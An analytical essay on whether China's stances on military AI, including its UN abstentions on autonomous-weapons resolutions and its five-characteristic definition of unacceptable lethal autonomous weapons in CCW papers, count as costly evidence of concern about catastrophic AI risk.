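# China's military AI positions as evidence about its concern over catastrophic AI risk

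## The dispute and how a military position can be evidence in it

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI in weapons, targeting, intelligence and command. China and the United States have the world's leading AI industries, and both are building the technology into their armed forces. Chinese officials say that AI must always stay under human control. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden each said that "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" should continue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) treats this exchange as a possible model for later understandings.

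China's conduct elsewhere in military diplomacy fits poorly with that language. Its delegation abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, and abstained again a year later. Its government has also stayed outside the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2023. By May 2026, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), 54 other countries supported it. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

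People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, disagree about whether China's leaders mean what they say about AI risk. If the leaders fear an AI disaster, the United States may be able to reach agreements with them that both sides would want to keep. If they talk about the risk only because it is useful, for example to look responsible while asking Washington to lift its controls on chip exports, the United States might be the only side that keeps an agreement.

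### What concern would mean for a government

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, through loss of human control, misuse or escalation to war. Someone concerned about it thinks such harm is likely enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent. Concern is harder to define for a government, because a government is many people. In China, the beliefs of Xi and the small group around him at the top of the Communist Party matter most. A diplomat's speech or a safety paper from a Shanghai laboratory is direct evidence about the diplomat or the laboratory, but only indirect evidence about that group.

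There is also more than one fear that could lead an official to say that people must stay in control of AI.

AI safety researchers who worry about catastrophe usually have loss of control in mind, meaning that a very capable system pursues ends its operators did not choose and they cannot stop it. A government that shared this worry would have reason to distrust its own systems as much as its rival's, and it would hold back in some areas even if nobody else did.

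A leader can fear accidental war without believing that AI could escape human control, because ordinary errors could start one. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, who wrote the CNAS piece, give the examples of an AI-run cyberattack that hits the wrong target and a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships. A leader worried about such accidents will want hotlines, shared rules of engagement and a person making the decisive choices. If the accident could lead to a large war, this fear falls within catastrophic AI risk as defined above, but we can infer little from it about whether the same leader worries that AI might escape control.

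The humanitarian worry is that machines will mistake civilians for soldiers and that no one will be held responsible for deaths. Much of the UN debate is about this worry. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the General Assembly's 2025 resolution stresses the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability". A government can sincerely hold this view and have no opinion about advanced AI.

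Fear of falling behind is a fear about power. Stokes and Remler describe the Chinese military's AI ambitions as clear but untested, in contrast to American forces, which have used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. A government in that position might want international rules that slow the leader down, or it might refuse any rule that would freeze the gap before it has caught up. Because this motive can explain both support for restrictions and opposition to them, it is difficult to rule out, and it complicates nearly every inference from China's record.

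Leaders who fear that terrorists will misuse a capable model are concerned about catastrophic AI risk, but that concern need not affect what they let their own militaries build. After Xi's meeting with President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments would work to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

### The two camps

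China hawks in the AI safety debate doubt that Chinese safety statements reflect real concern, and they want the United States to keep its lead in AI. A person can hold either view without the other. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues for tighter export controls to preserve the largest possible lead over China. Yet he also says that this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and he favors agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI. The doubt about motives is based more on China's record of keeping its commitments. Stokes and Remler, who support talks, concede that Beijing complied poorly with earlier bilateral agreements such as the 2015 deal on cybersecurity, and they expect skeptics to warn that any agreement on military AI would constrain the United States more than China.

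Cooperation advocates think Chinese concern is real enough, or the two countries' interests close enough, to make agreements worth seeking. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, relies on Chinese concern in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He recalls that the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He thinks matters have changed since. His main evidence is that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks and obtained results that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American developer Anthropic, called similar to his company's. This is good evidence of concern among Chinese researchers, but weaker evidence of concern in the Politburo.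 Stokes and Remler rely on shared interest instead, and consider military AI the most tractable subject for talks because neither side wants unintended escalation. Singer still rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, and Stokes and Remler still expect the two countries to remain fierce rivals.

How much sincerity matters depends on the kind of agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange testing methods and safety practices, without making either side's conduct conditional on the other's. Such exchanges can work even between parties who distrust each other completely. A promise that neither side can check, such as a pledge to keep AI out of some part of a command network, depends much more on whether the other side wants to keep it.

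### Weapons, forums and kinds of control

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. For example, an operator might launch a drone toward an area and leave its software to find and strike a vehicle there. States dispute the exact definition, which matters because a ban with a narrow enough definition would prohibit almost nothing. The Associated Press reported activists' view that armies have already used such drones in a few conflicts, though not yet widely (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

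States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that meets in Geneva. The convention is a framework, and the actual rules sit in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision. (The General Assembly in New York votes by majority, but its resolutions on these weapons do not bind anyone.)

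The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW body that drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons. States were careful not to commit themselves when they set its mandate. As Human Rights Watch (2024) reported, the parties told the group in November 2023 to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open what kind of instrument it would be. Many participants favor a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The group agreed on a text in September 2026.

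The CCW's review conference in November 2026 then had to decide whether to turn that work into a treaty negotiation. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording is specific. At the start of the week, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, that majority gave up the protocol for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed from the text, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

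Human control means a person's ability to decide on, supervise or stop a machine's use of force. Specialists distinguish two common arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine may find a target and recommend an attack, but it cannot fire until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the machine attacks on its own while a person watches and can call it off. The difference between them depends on how much time the person has. A supervisor with four seconds to veto a missile interceptor has much less control than one with ten minutes to recall a drone, though both are on the loop. Approval may also provide little control if an officer must clear hundreds of recommended targets in an hour. A government that endorses "human control" therefore commits itself to little until someone specifies the decision, the time available and the information the person has.

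Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, the networks that carry their data, and the channel that carries orders to missile crews. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, some of them former military officials, worry that false or corrupted data could enter an AI-assisted system and lead leaders to make a hasty or mistaken decision to launch. A person can be formally in charge throughout and still decide wrongly because the system supplied the wrong information.

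The scope of a promise about NC3 therefore matters. Xi and Biden spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI. A state could let software sort its early-warning data and still honor the Xi–Biden wording, but the Assembly's wording would at least raise questions about who oversees the software. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), nine states voted against the Assembly's text, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France but not China.

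### Why a military position can count as evidence

A government gives up almost nothing by making speeches about AI safety, but it can give up a good deal by restraining its military. A drone that needs a person's approval for each strike is slower than one that does not, and it may be useless once an enemy jams its radio link. A government that accepts this handicap, particularly when its rival has not, gives up something generals value. Analysts call this a *costly signal*, an act that requires enough sacrifice that someone without the belief or intention in question would probably not do it. This is why arms control is relevant to a question about a government's beliefs.

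The same reasoning applies in everyday life. Suppose a patient who smokes tells his doctor that he is worried about his heart. Of every 100 worried smokers, 90 would say this, but so would 80 of every 100 unworried ones. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. Multiplying the odds held beforehand by this ratio gives the new odds. A doctor who began at even odds would now put the chance that the man is worried at about 53 percent, only slightly higher than before.

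Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a smoker is worried about his health. If 30 in 100 worried smokers quit within a year and only 5 in 100 unworried ones do, the ratio is 6, and seeing him quit raises the doctor's estimate to about 86 percent. If he keeps smoking, the ratio is 70 to 95, or about 0.74, and the estimate falls only to 42 percent. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is typical. Quitting is hard and many worried people fail, so failing to quit is much weaker evidence that a smoker is unworried than quitting is that he is worried. Similarly, a great power's refusal to limit its weapons is much weaker evidence that it is unconcerned about their risks than accepting limits would be that it is concerned.

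The smoker's case also shows how an apparent sacrifice can mislead. If cigarettes have just doubled in price, unworried people will be quitting too, and the ratio drops. If the man has never smoked, he gives up nothing by promising to stay off cigarettes. MacCarthy and Schonander read the 2024 nuclear statement much like the never-smoker's promise. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear use, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Stokes and Remler mention a year of "grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed. That effort may show that Beijing saw value in withholding its consent, but it doesn't show that the restraint itself was a sacrifice.

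A diplomatic position often commits a state to little. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a state that expects Russia to block a treaty can support it without expecting to be bound by it. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the news site Bot Mutiny, lists China among the states that voiced support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one, that November. Chinese diplomats may have meant it, but Russia had objected from the opening day, so China's statement must have been nearly as likely if it had no concern about catastrophic AI risk as if it did.

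Abstentions are also ambiguous because states with very different outlooks abstain. In December 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's list, Estonia, India, Poland and Ukraine abstained alongside China, and few people would conclude that all of them are indifferent to AI disasters. The United States voted against the following year's resolution in December 2025. Less than six months later, its treasury secretary announced talks with China on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. A government may dislike rules on its weapons and still fear what advanced AI could do.

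The items in a long record are not all independent evidence. Two abstentions a year apart on similar texts probably reflect one standing policy, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count that policy twice. A vote on drones, a pledge about nuclear launch and a procurement decision by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, are closer to independent, because different officials make them, giving up different things for different reasons.

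## China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon

Between 2016 and 2022, Chinese diplomats wrote a series of papers for the CCW describing which autonomous weapons they would be willing to ban. The offer counts as a costly signal if their definition covers systems that the PLA wants, because China would give something up by accepting a ban, but not if it covers only systems that no army would build. The definition also mentions weapons that learn beyond what people expected of them, which is close to the loss of control that AI safety researchers worry about.

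### The papers of 2016 and 2018

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) is mostly about the laws of war. The delegation doubted that an autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians. It wrote that such a weapon could not make proportionate decisions, which weigh expected harm to civilians against military gain, and that it would be difficult to assign responsibility for the weapon's actions. It also expected these weapons to make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. It thought national reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems because the reviews differ between states and are not binding. The delegation therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

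The 1995 laser protocol is a narrow precedent. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban developing them, and it does not apply when a laser with another military purpose happens to blind someone.

In the same 2016 paper, the delegation rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. The complaint was fair, because "human control" can mean many things. By 2022, China had settled on something close to a requirement that people be able to switch the weapon off.

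China listed the five characteristics in its paper for the GGE's April 2018 session, where delegations were discussing how to characterize LAWS (GGE on LAWS, 2018). According to the paper, a LAWS is lethal, operates without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves by learning. At that stage the list defined LAWS in general, so a weapon with an off switch did not count as one.

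Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that the later paper omitted the earlier one's support for a binding protocol. In it, China called only for considering how general legal norms apply, and warned against prejudging outcomes in ways that might impede AI development. Kania also cites the 2011 entry for "artificial intelligence weapon" in the PLA's dictionary of military terms, which covers any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Many weapons would meet this definition but not the one China's diplomats use.

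On April 13, a few days after submitting the 2018 paper, the delegation announced that China wanted a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. According to Kania, the campaign also noted that the delegation had stressed its ban would apply only to use. Also on April 13, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

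The contest did not contradict the announcement, because a state that gives up only the use of a weapon may still design, test and stockpile it. A ban on use covers most of the danger to civilians, since a weapon in storage harms nobody. But someone worried that a machine might escape its operators would also want limits on development, because a system could escape control during testing.

Later statements also covered development. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 statement in which China supported a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend at any time. The South China Morning Post reported that in December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told the CCW's review conference that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons.

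### Two categories in 2022

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. The five characteristics now described only the unacceptable group. A drone with an off switch, which had fallen outside China's 2018 definition altogether, became a candidate for regulation, but the group of weapons that China proposed to ban hardly changed.

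China's proposal resembles the two-tier approach that many other governments favor. According to *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a chapter in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the first tier of that approach would prohibit LAWS that armies cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law. China's first tier covers far fewer weapons. For the weapons it would only regulate, China wants countries to choose their own measures in light of their "national situation", so two governments could regulate the same drone quite differently and both follow the proposal.

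### The five characteristics

**Lethality.** Under China's definition, an unacceptable weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". China judges lethality by what the weapon carries, regardless of whether anyone dies in a given attack. This avoids the problem that a weapon's lethality can depend on its use. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that a household hammer may or may not be lethal depending on how someone uses it, and that high explosive can be non-lethal if soldiers fire it only at equipment. Almost any armed drone meets China's requirement, but weapons that only injure or disable do not, and some governments dislike that exclusion. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate objected that the word "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians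 from injury and their property from damage.

**Autonomy.** China considers a weapon autonomous only if it carries out "the entire process" of a task without human intervention or control. China divides an attack into links, such as observing, deciding and acting, and argues that autonomy in some of them does not necessarily have indiscriminate effects. Under a strict reading, a single human decision anywhere in the task excludes a weapon from the definition. The paper doesn't specify when the task begins. A person launches every weapon, so no weapon can meet the condition unless the task starts after launch.

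The GGE's draft wording is easier to meet than China's. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) requires only that no operator intervene in finding, choosing and attacking the target, and a weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand.

**Impossibility of termination** means that once the operation has started, "there is no way to terminate" it. This is separate from autonomy. People make every decision up to firing an artillery shell but cannot recall it afterward, while an air-defense gun may fire by itself and still have an off switch. Engineers can usually take a weapon out of this category cheaply by adding a radio command that makes it land or destroy itself. China does not say how the criterion applies when an enemy is jamming the radio.

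**Indiscriminate killing.** The device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The laws of war already forbid weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so it has accepted this rule. The PLA therefore already cannot legally use such a weapon. It would also be a poor weapon, since it would not distinguish the soldiers who launched it from the enemy.

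**Evolution.** The device teaches itself from what it meets in the field, and its abilities grow "in a degree exceeding human expectations". Any weapon whose software stays fixed after launch lacks this characteristic. An old-fashioned landmine shows how much that matters. The mine is lethal, nobody controls it once soldiers have buried it, many types have no off switch, and it kills whoever steps on it. It arguably has every characteristic except evolution. (China would probably reply that a mine is automatic and not autonomous, a distinction it wants the GGE to draw.)

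The condition is also hard to apply. The paper doesn't specify whether it means the expectations of the engineers, the commander or the officials who review new weapons. What a weapon learns can exceed the engineers' expectations only if they did not foresee it, and in that case nobody could have identified the weapon as unacceptable before its use. China seems to have seen part of the problem, because it invited other states to propose "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

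### Whether a weapon must have all five

Mako reads the five characteristics as cumulative, so a weapon lacking any one of them would not be banned. The paper's wording at first looks more open-ended, because China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five.

The phrase could support either a wider or a narrower ban. If the list gives examples of what can make a weapon unacceptable, adding a sixth feature would ban more weapons. If every unacceptable weapon must have all the listed features, adding a sixth would ban fewer. The grammar fits the narrower reading at least as well as the wider one.

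In the paper's next paragraph, China suggests a treaty to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics" and proposes prohibiting nothing else, which removes most of the doubt. Mako's reading is correct as an account of what China has offered to ban.

A weapon that falls outside this definition is not automatically acceptable to China. Its paper describes acceptable autonomous weapons as "always under human control". People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China asks states to sort autonomous weapons into these two categories, but some weapons fit neither. For example, a missile that chooses its target carefully but cannot be recalled is not indiscriminate, so it lacks one of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend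 it.

The paper offers little support for banning the group in between as well, beyond the possible inference that whatever is not acceptable must be unacceptable. Such a ban would be demanding, since it would cover any autonomous weapon that its operators could not call back. China has had years to adopt this reading, but according to Mako, the cumulative threshold had not changed in China's contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

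The gap may be deliberate. Kania thought in 2018 that China was keeping its legal position ambiguous to leave itself room to develop weapons, and *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies the strategic use of ambiguity as a principle of China's domestic debate on the subject. The gap could also be the result of loose drafting, which is common in diplomatic papers. Either way, a government could cite China's paper in support of a strict rule or a lax one.

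### Three weapons under the test

The table shows how the test applies to three hypothetical weapons. The last two rows give the results under the cumulative reading and under China's description of acceptable weapons.

| | Loitering munition with an abort link | Swarm that has lost its link | Self-updating weapon beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No | Arguable | Yes |
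| Impossibility of termination | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Not at launch |
| Evolution | No | No | Probably |
| In the proposed ban? | No | No | Not at launch |
| Acceptable? | Probably | Not once the link fails | No |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a soldier sends one toward a road, its software picks out a military truck, and the soldier can call off the attack until the last few seconds. Nobody approved the strike on that truck, yet the weapon has only one of the five characteristics. The GGE's characterization would probably cover it. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said for the record that a system still falls within the definition if people give it a category of targets and it chooses which ones to engage.

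A case from Libya shows how far the GGE's and China's definitions differ. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive maintained that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button. Bode and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly verify which account is right. Under the GGE's definition, whether the Kargu-2 was a LAWS depends on the answer. The answer matters much less under China's definition, because even if the panel was right, the proposed ban would not cover the drone unless it was also unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn.

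The swarm is a harder case. Suppose an army sends thirty drones to attack armored vehicles, and ten minutes later the enemy jams their radio link. If the drones are programmed to land or return when this happens, they would probably remain acceptable. If they continue the attack, nobody can control or stop them any longer, but somebody could at the start, and China's condition is an absence of control during the *entire* task. An official who wanted to classify the swarm as unacceptable could argue that the task began again when the link failed. He would still have to show that the drones attack indiscriminately and learn, and these drones don't do either.

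A swarm that keeps attacking after jamming cuts off contact is the most important case for judging China's sincerity, because jamming is routine in war and a swarm that can fight through it is valuable. In its 2022 paper, China says the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce a weapon's dependence on people and outside resources and to help it survive in battle. A ban on weapons that keep attacking after losing contact would deprive the PLA of a useful capability, and China has not proposed one. The paper implies that such a swarm is no longer acceptable, but specifies no consequence.

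The self-updating weapon could be an armed underwater drone that patrols for weeks and retrains its target-recognition software on the ships it meets. Its operators cannot recall it because radio barely penetrates seawater. In time it starts attacking types of vessel that nobody told it to attack. It is lethal, autonomous, unstoppable and evolving, but the proposed ban does not apply as long as it still distinguishes warships from ferries, because it isn't indiscriminate. If its learning goes wrong and it begins sinking whatever it finds, it meets the full definition, but only after it has been launched. Of the three weapons, this one comes closest to what AI safety researchers fear, and a treaty on China's terms would not clearly prohibit its launch.

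### The critics and the Chinese delegates

Bode and colleagues call the threshold extremely high and object that it leaves out problematic weapons with lower levels of autonomy. Kania thought a ban on these terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize semi-autonomous weapons, and even fully autonomous ones that lacked one of the listed features. Mako considers the position comfortable and almost risk-free for Beijing because it excludes many systems that China is developing.

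The Chinese delegates to the GGE interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) did not regard the definition as narrow. They believed that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

The delegates' answer is somewhat persuasive. The laser protocol is a precedent for banning a small class of weapons before armies depend on them. AI has also advanced quickly since the interviews, so a definition that seemed to describe science fiction in 2018 may soon seem realistic.

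But the delegates addressed only part of the criticism. They predicted weapons without human oversight, which would meet the condition of autonomy and perhaps that of termination. They gave no reason to expect that anyone would build a weapon that was also indiscriminate, and armies have good reason not to. Better sensors and software also make indiscriminate weapons less likely, because they help a weapon tell its targets apart. As weapons improve, more of them may become fully autonomous while fewer meet all five conditions.

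The reference to the United States also fits Bode and colleagues' argument that China's main concern is geopolitical, because more advanced states might use autonomous weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony, and a ban could restrain those rivals. They attribute China's support for a ban to this nearer threat rather than to a remote scenario in which robots take over. When they wrote in early 2023, China had published no national law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons. A unilateral pledge never to build a weapon with all five characteristics would have required China to give up almost nothing. China had not publicly made one, which suggests that it valued a treaty mainly for binding others, or that nobody in Beijing thought the pledge worth making.

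China's narrow list did not prevent agreement on a broader definition of LAWS. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries, the number of parties to the CCW, had accepted a text defining these weapons, so China evidently did not block it. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that China uses its list to obstruct the talks, because accepting a definition does not oblige a government to ban any weapon it covers, and China still supports a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature".

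### Evolution and the fear of losing control

The evolution criterion is the part of the Chinese papers that most resembles AI safety concerns. A machine that learns by itself, acquires abilities its makers did not expect and keeps operating despite attempts to stop it fits the usual description of a loss-of-control scenario. China was using this language by April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT made advanced AI a routine subject of diplomacy, so the delegation can't have adopted it in response to that later interest. The 2018 paper also recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control". At the least, someone involved in drafting these papers had thought about machines that exceed their instructions.

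China's use of the evolution criterion is evidence against a fear of self-expanding weapons. A government that feared them would want evolution to be enough for a ban, at least when combined with the impossibility of termination. China instead made evolution one of five conditions, all of which a weapon must meet to be banned, and each added condition shrinks the set of banned weapons. The evolution criterion exempts every weapon with fixed software, including weapons that kill indiscriminately. The clause does very little to prevent runaway machines, even if its drafters did fear them.

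The 2022 paper's justification is also humanitarian: it describes weapons with all five characteristics as "anti-human" and as posing significant humanitarian risks. China's 2016 objections concerned civilians, accountability and the ease of starting wars. None of these objections depends on a machine becoming more capable than people expected.

The position may also be a compromise among officials who wanted different things. Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute China's ambivalence on LAWS to competing practices in its economy, science, defense and diplomacy. A diplomat sincerely worried about learning machines could have contributed the phrase, and colleagues who wanted to protect weapons programs could have insisted on the cumulative structure. The criterion would then be evidence of one official's views but very little evidence of Xi's. The likelihood ratio for concern among China's leaders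 is probably only slightly above 1.

The PLA has its own reasons to avoid weapons that might disobey. Kania describes a command culture that centralizes control and hesitates to trust even human subordinates with much independence. She thought the military was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, although it seemed comfortable with a person supervising "on" the loop. The PLA is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its first duty is to keep the Party in power. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson likewise find that the Chinese debate puts Party-led human control first. Kania recalls a chatbot in China that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Officials who would not tolerate that answer from a chatbot would probably not want a missile that rewrites its own instructions, whether or not they believed that AI could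 cause a catastrophe.

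## China's votes and negotiating on autonomous weapons at the UN

China gave up little by offering to ban weapons that met all five of its conditions. From 2023, other governments asked it to support broader rules, both in General Assembly votes in New York and in the drafting of a possible treaty in Geneva. In both places, China had a chance to back its language about human control by giving up more.

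### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on each text in October or November. The full Assembly then votes on the committee's recommendation, usually in December.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
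|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 1, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstained | For | Against |
| General Assembly, December 22, 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| First Committee, November 5, 2024 | 161–3–13 | Abstained | For | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| First Committee, November 6, 2025 | 156–5–8 | Abstained | Against | Against |
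| General Assembly, December 1, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| First Committee, October 29, 2026 | 163 for | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The totals are a poor measure of shifts in opinion because attendance changes between the two votes. The whole rise from 161 to 166 in late 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

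The votes of individual governments are more informative. China abstained all six times from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 and 2024 the United States voted yes, so China was the less supportive of the two. In November 2025, under the Trump administration, the United States switched to no, which left China between the American position and that of the majority.

Some other governments have changed their votes. In November 2023, India was one of five states that voted no and North Korea was one of eight that abstained, according to Computer Weekly. A year later, India abstained and North Korea voted no, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Only China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained both times. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the 2024 abstainers were investing heavily in military AI.

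In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest text, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). That total doesn't show whether China abstained or voted yes, so China's pattern of abstaining is certain only through December 2025.

The resolutions are not binding, and more than 150 states supported each of them, so a yes vote would have committed China to little. A government that only wanted credit for caring about AI risk would probably have voted yes. China's abstentions are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the hawks' suspicion, that Chinese diplomats will endorse whatever sounds responsible. The abstentions suggest that Beijing takes these texts seriously, perhaps as a step toward a treaty that it would later have to accept or refuse. A state that wants to keep its weapons options open would behave this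 way.

The content of the 2025 resolution makes China's abstention harder to reconcile with concern about catastrophic AI risk. According to Stop Killer Robots, the resolution expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors. These dangers are closer to catastrophic risk than the harm to civilians that dominated China's own papers. But an abstention applies to the whole text, and a government may share the fears in a resolution's preamble while disagreeing with its requests.

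### "When the conditions are mature"

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) is the best available guide to China's reasons for its November 2025 vote. The government published this speech to the First Committee eight days before the vote. In it, China called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first reach consensus on working characterizations of the weapons and on the scope of regulation.

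The delegation also spoke of "huge risks" from military AI and urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons. But its wording on control was weaker than in October 2024, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement that weapon systems should remain under human control. In the 2025 statement, the delegation asked only for the use of AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", without specifying who should control it. This one change in wording may mean nothing, but it shows how easily China can weaken the commitment.

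China's preference for the CCW doesn't explain its votes very well. Russia, which voted no, made a similar argument in November 2023, when its delegate, Belousov, called the resolution an attempt to undermine the GGE's work in Geneva, according to the UN meeting record. The complaint had some basis in 2024, when the Assembly arranged separate consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. But the 2025 resolution called for the CCW itself to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots. A government whose main worry was the forum could have supported that request.

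China wants states to agree on what a LAWS is, and on which weapons the rules will cover, before they start negotiating. In August 2026, Algeria's delegate argued the opposite on behalf of the African parties to the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said remaining differences "can and should continue to be addressed" during negotiations and should not delay the process.

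China's preference for agreeing on a treaty's subject before drafting it has some merit. In a body that decides by consensus, negotiators who disagree about the subject may spend years on a text that one of them then vetoes. A government also has reason to ask which of its weapons a treaty would cover before it agrees to write one.

Scope is one of the main things treaty negotiations are meant to settle, so a state that insists on consensus about scope beforehand is asking for much of the treaty to be agreed before negotiations start. The consensus rule makes this worse, because a single government, including China's, can keep the conditions for negotiating from maturing by continuing to disagree. China has also never published a test for whether those conditions have matured.

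China did not always ask for agreement on a definition first. It supported a binding protocol in 2016 and announced in April 2018 that it wanted a new one, though states had not agreed on a definition in either year. Its wording in 2025 was more cautious, and in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, China (2025) did not mention a binding treaty at all. China welcomed more GGE discussions, hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible" and called for "adhering to consensus-building". The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the paper covers the whole convention and gives more space to landmine clearance than to autonomous weapons.

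### The rolling text

The GGE worked from 2024 to 2026 on a single draft, which delegates called the rolling text. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it after each round of comments. The text followed the two-tier approach and required human judgment and control. China could have accepted much of this structure, since its own 2022 proposal also had two tiers. The dispute was over how many weapons would go in each tier.

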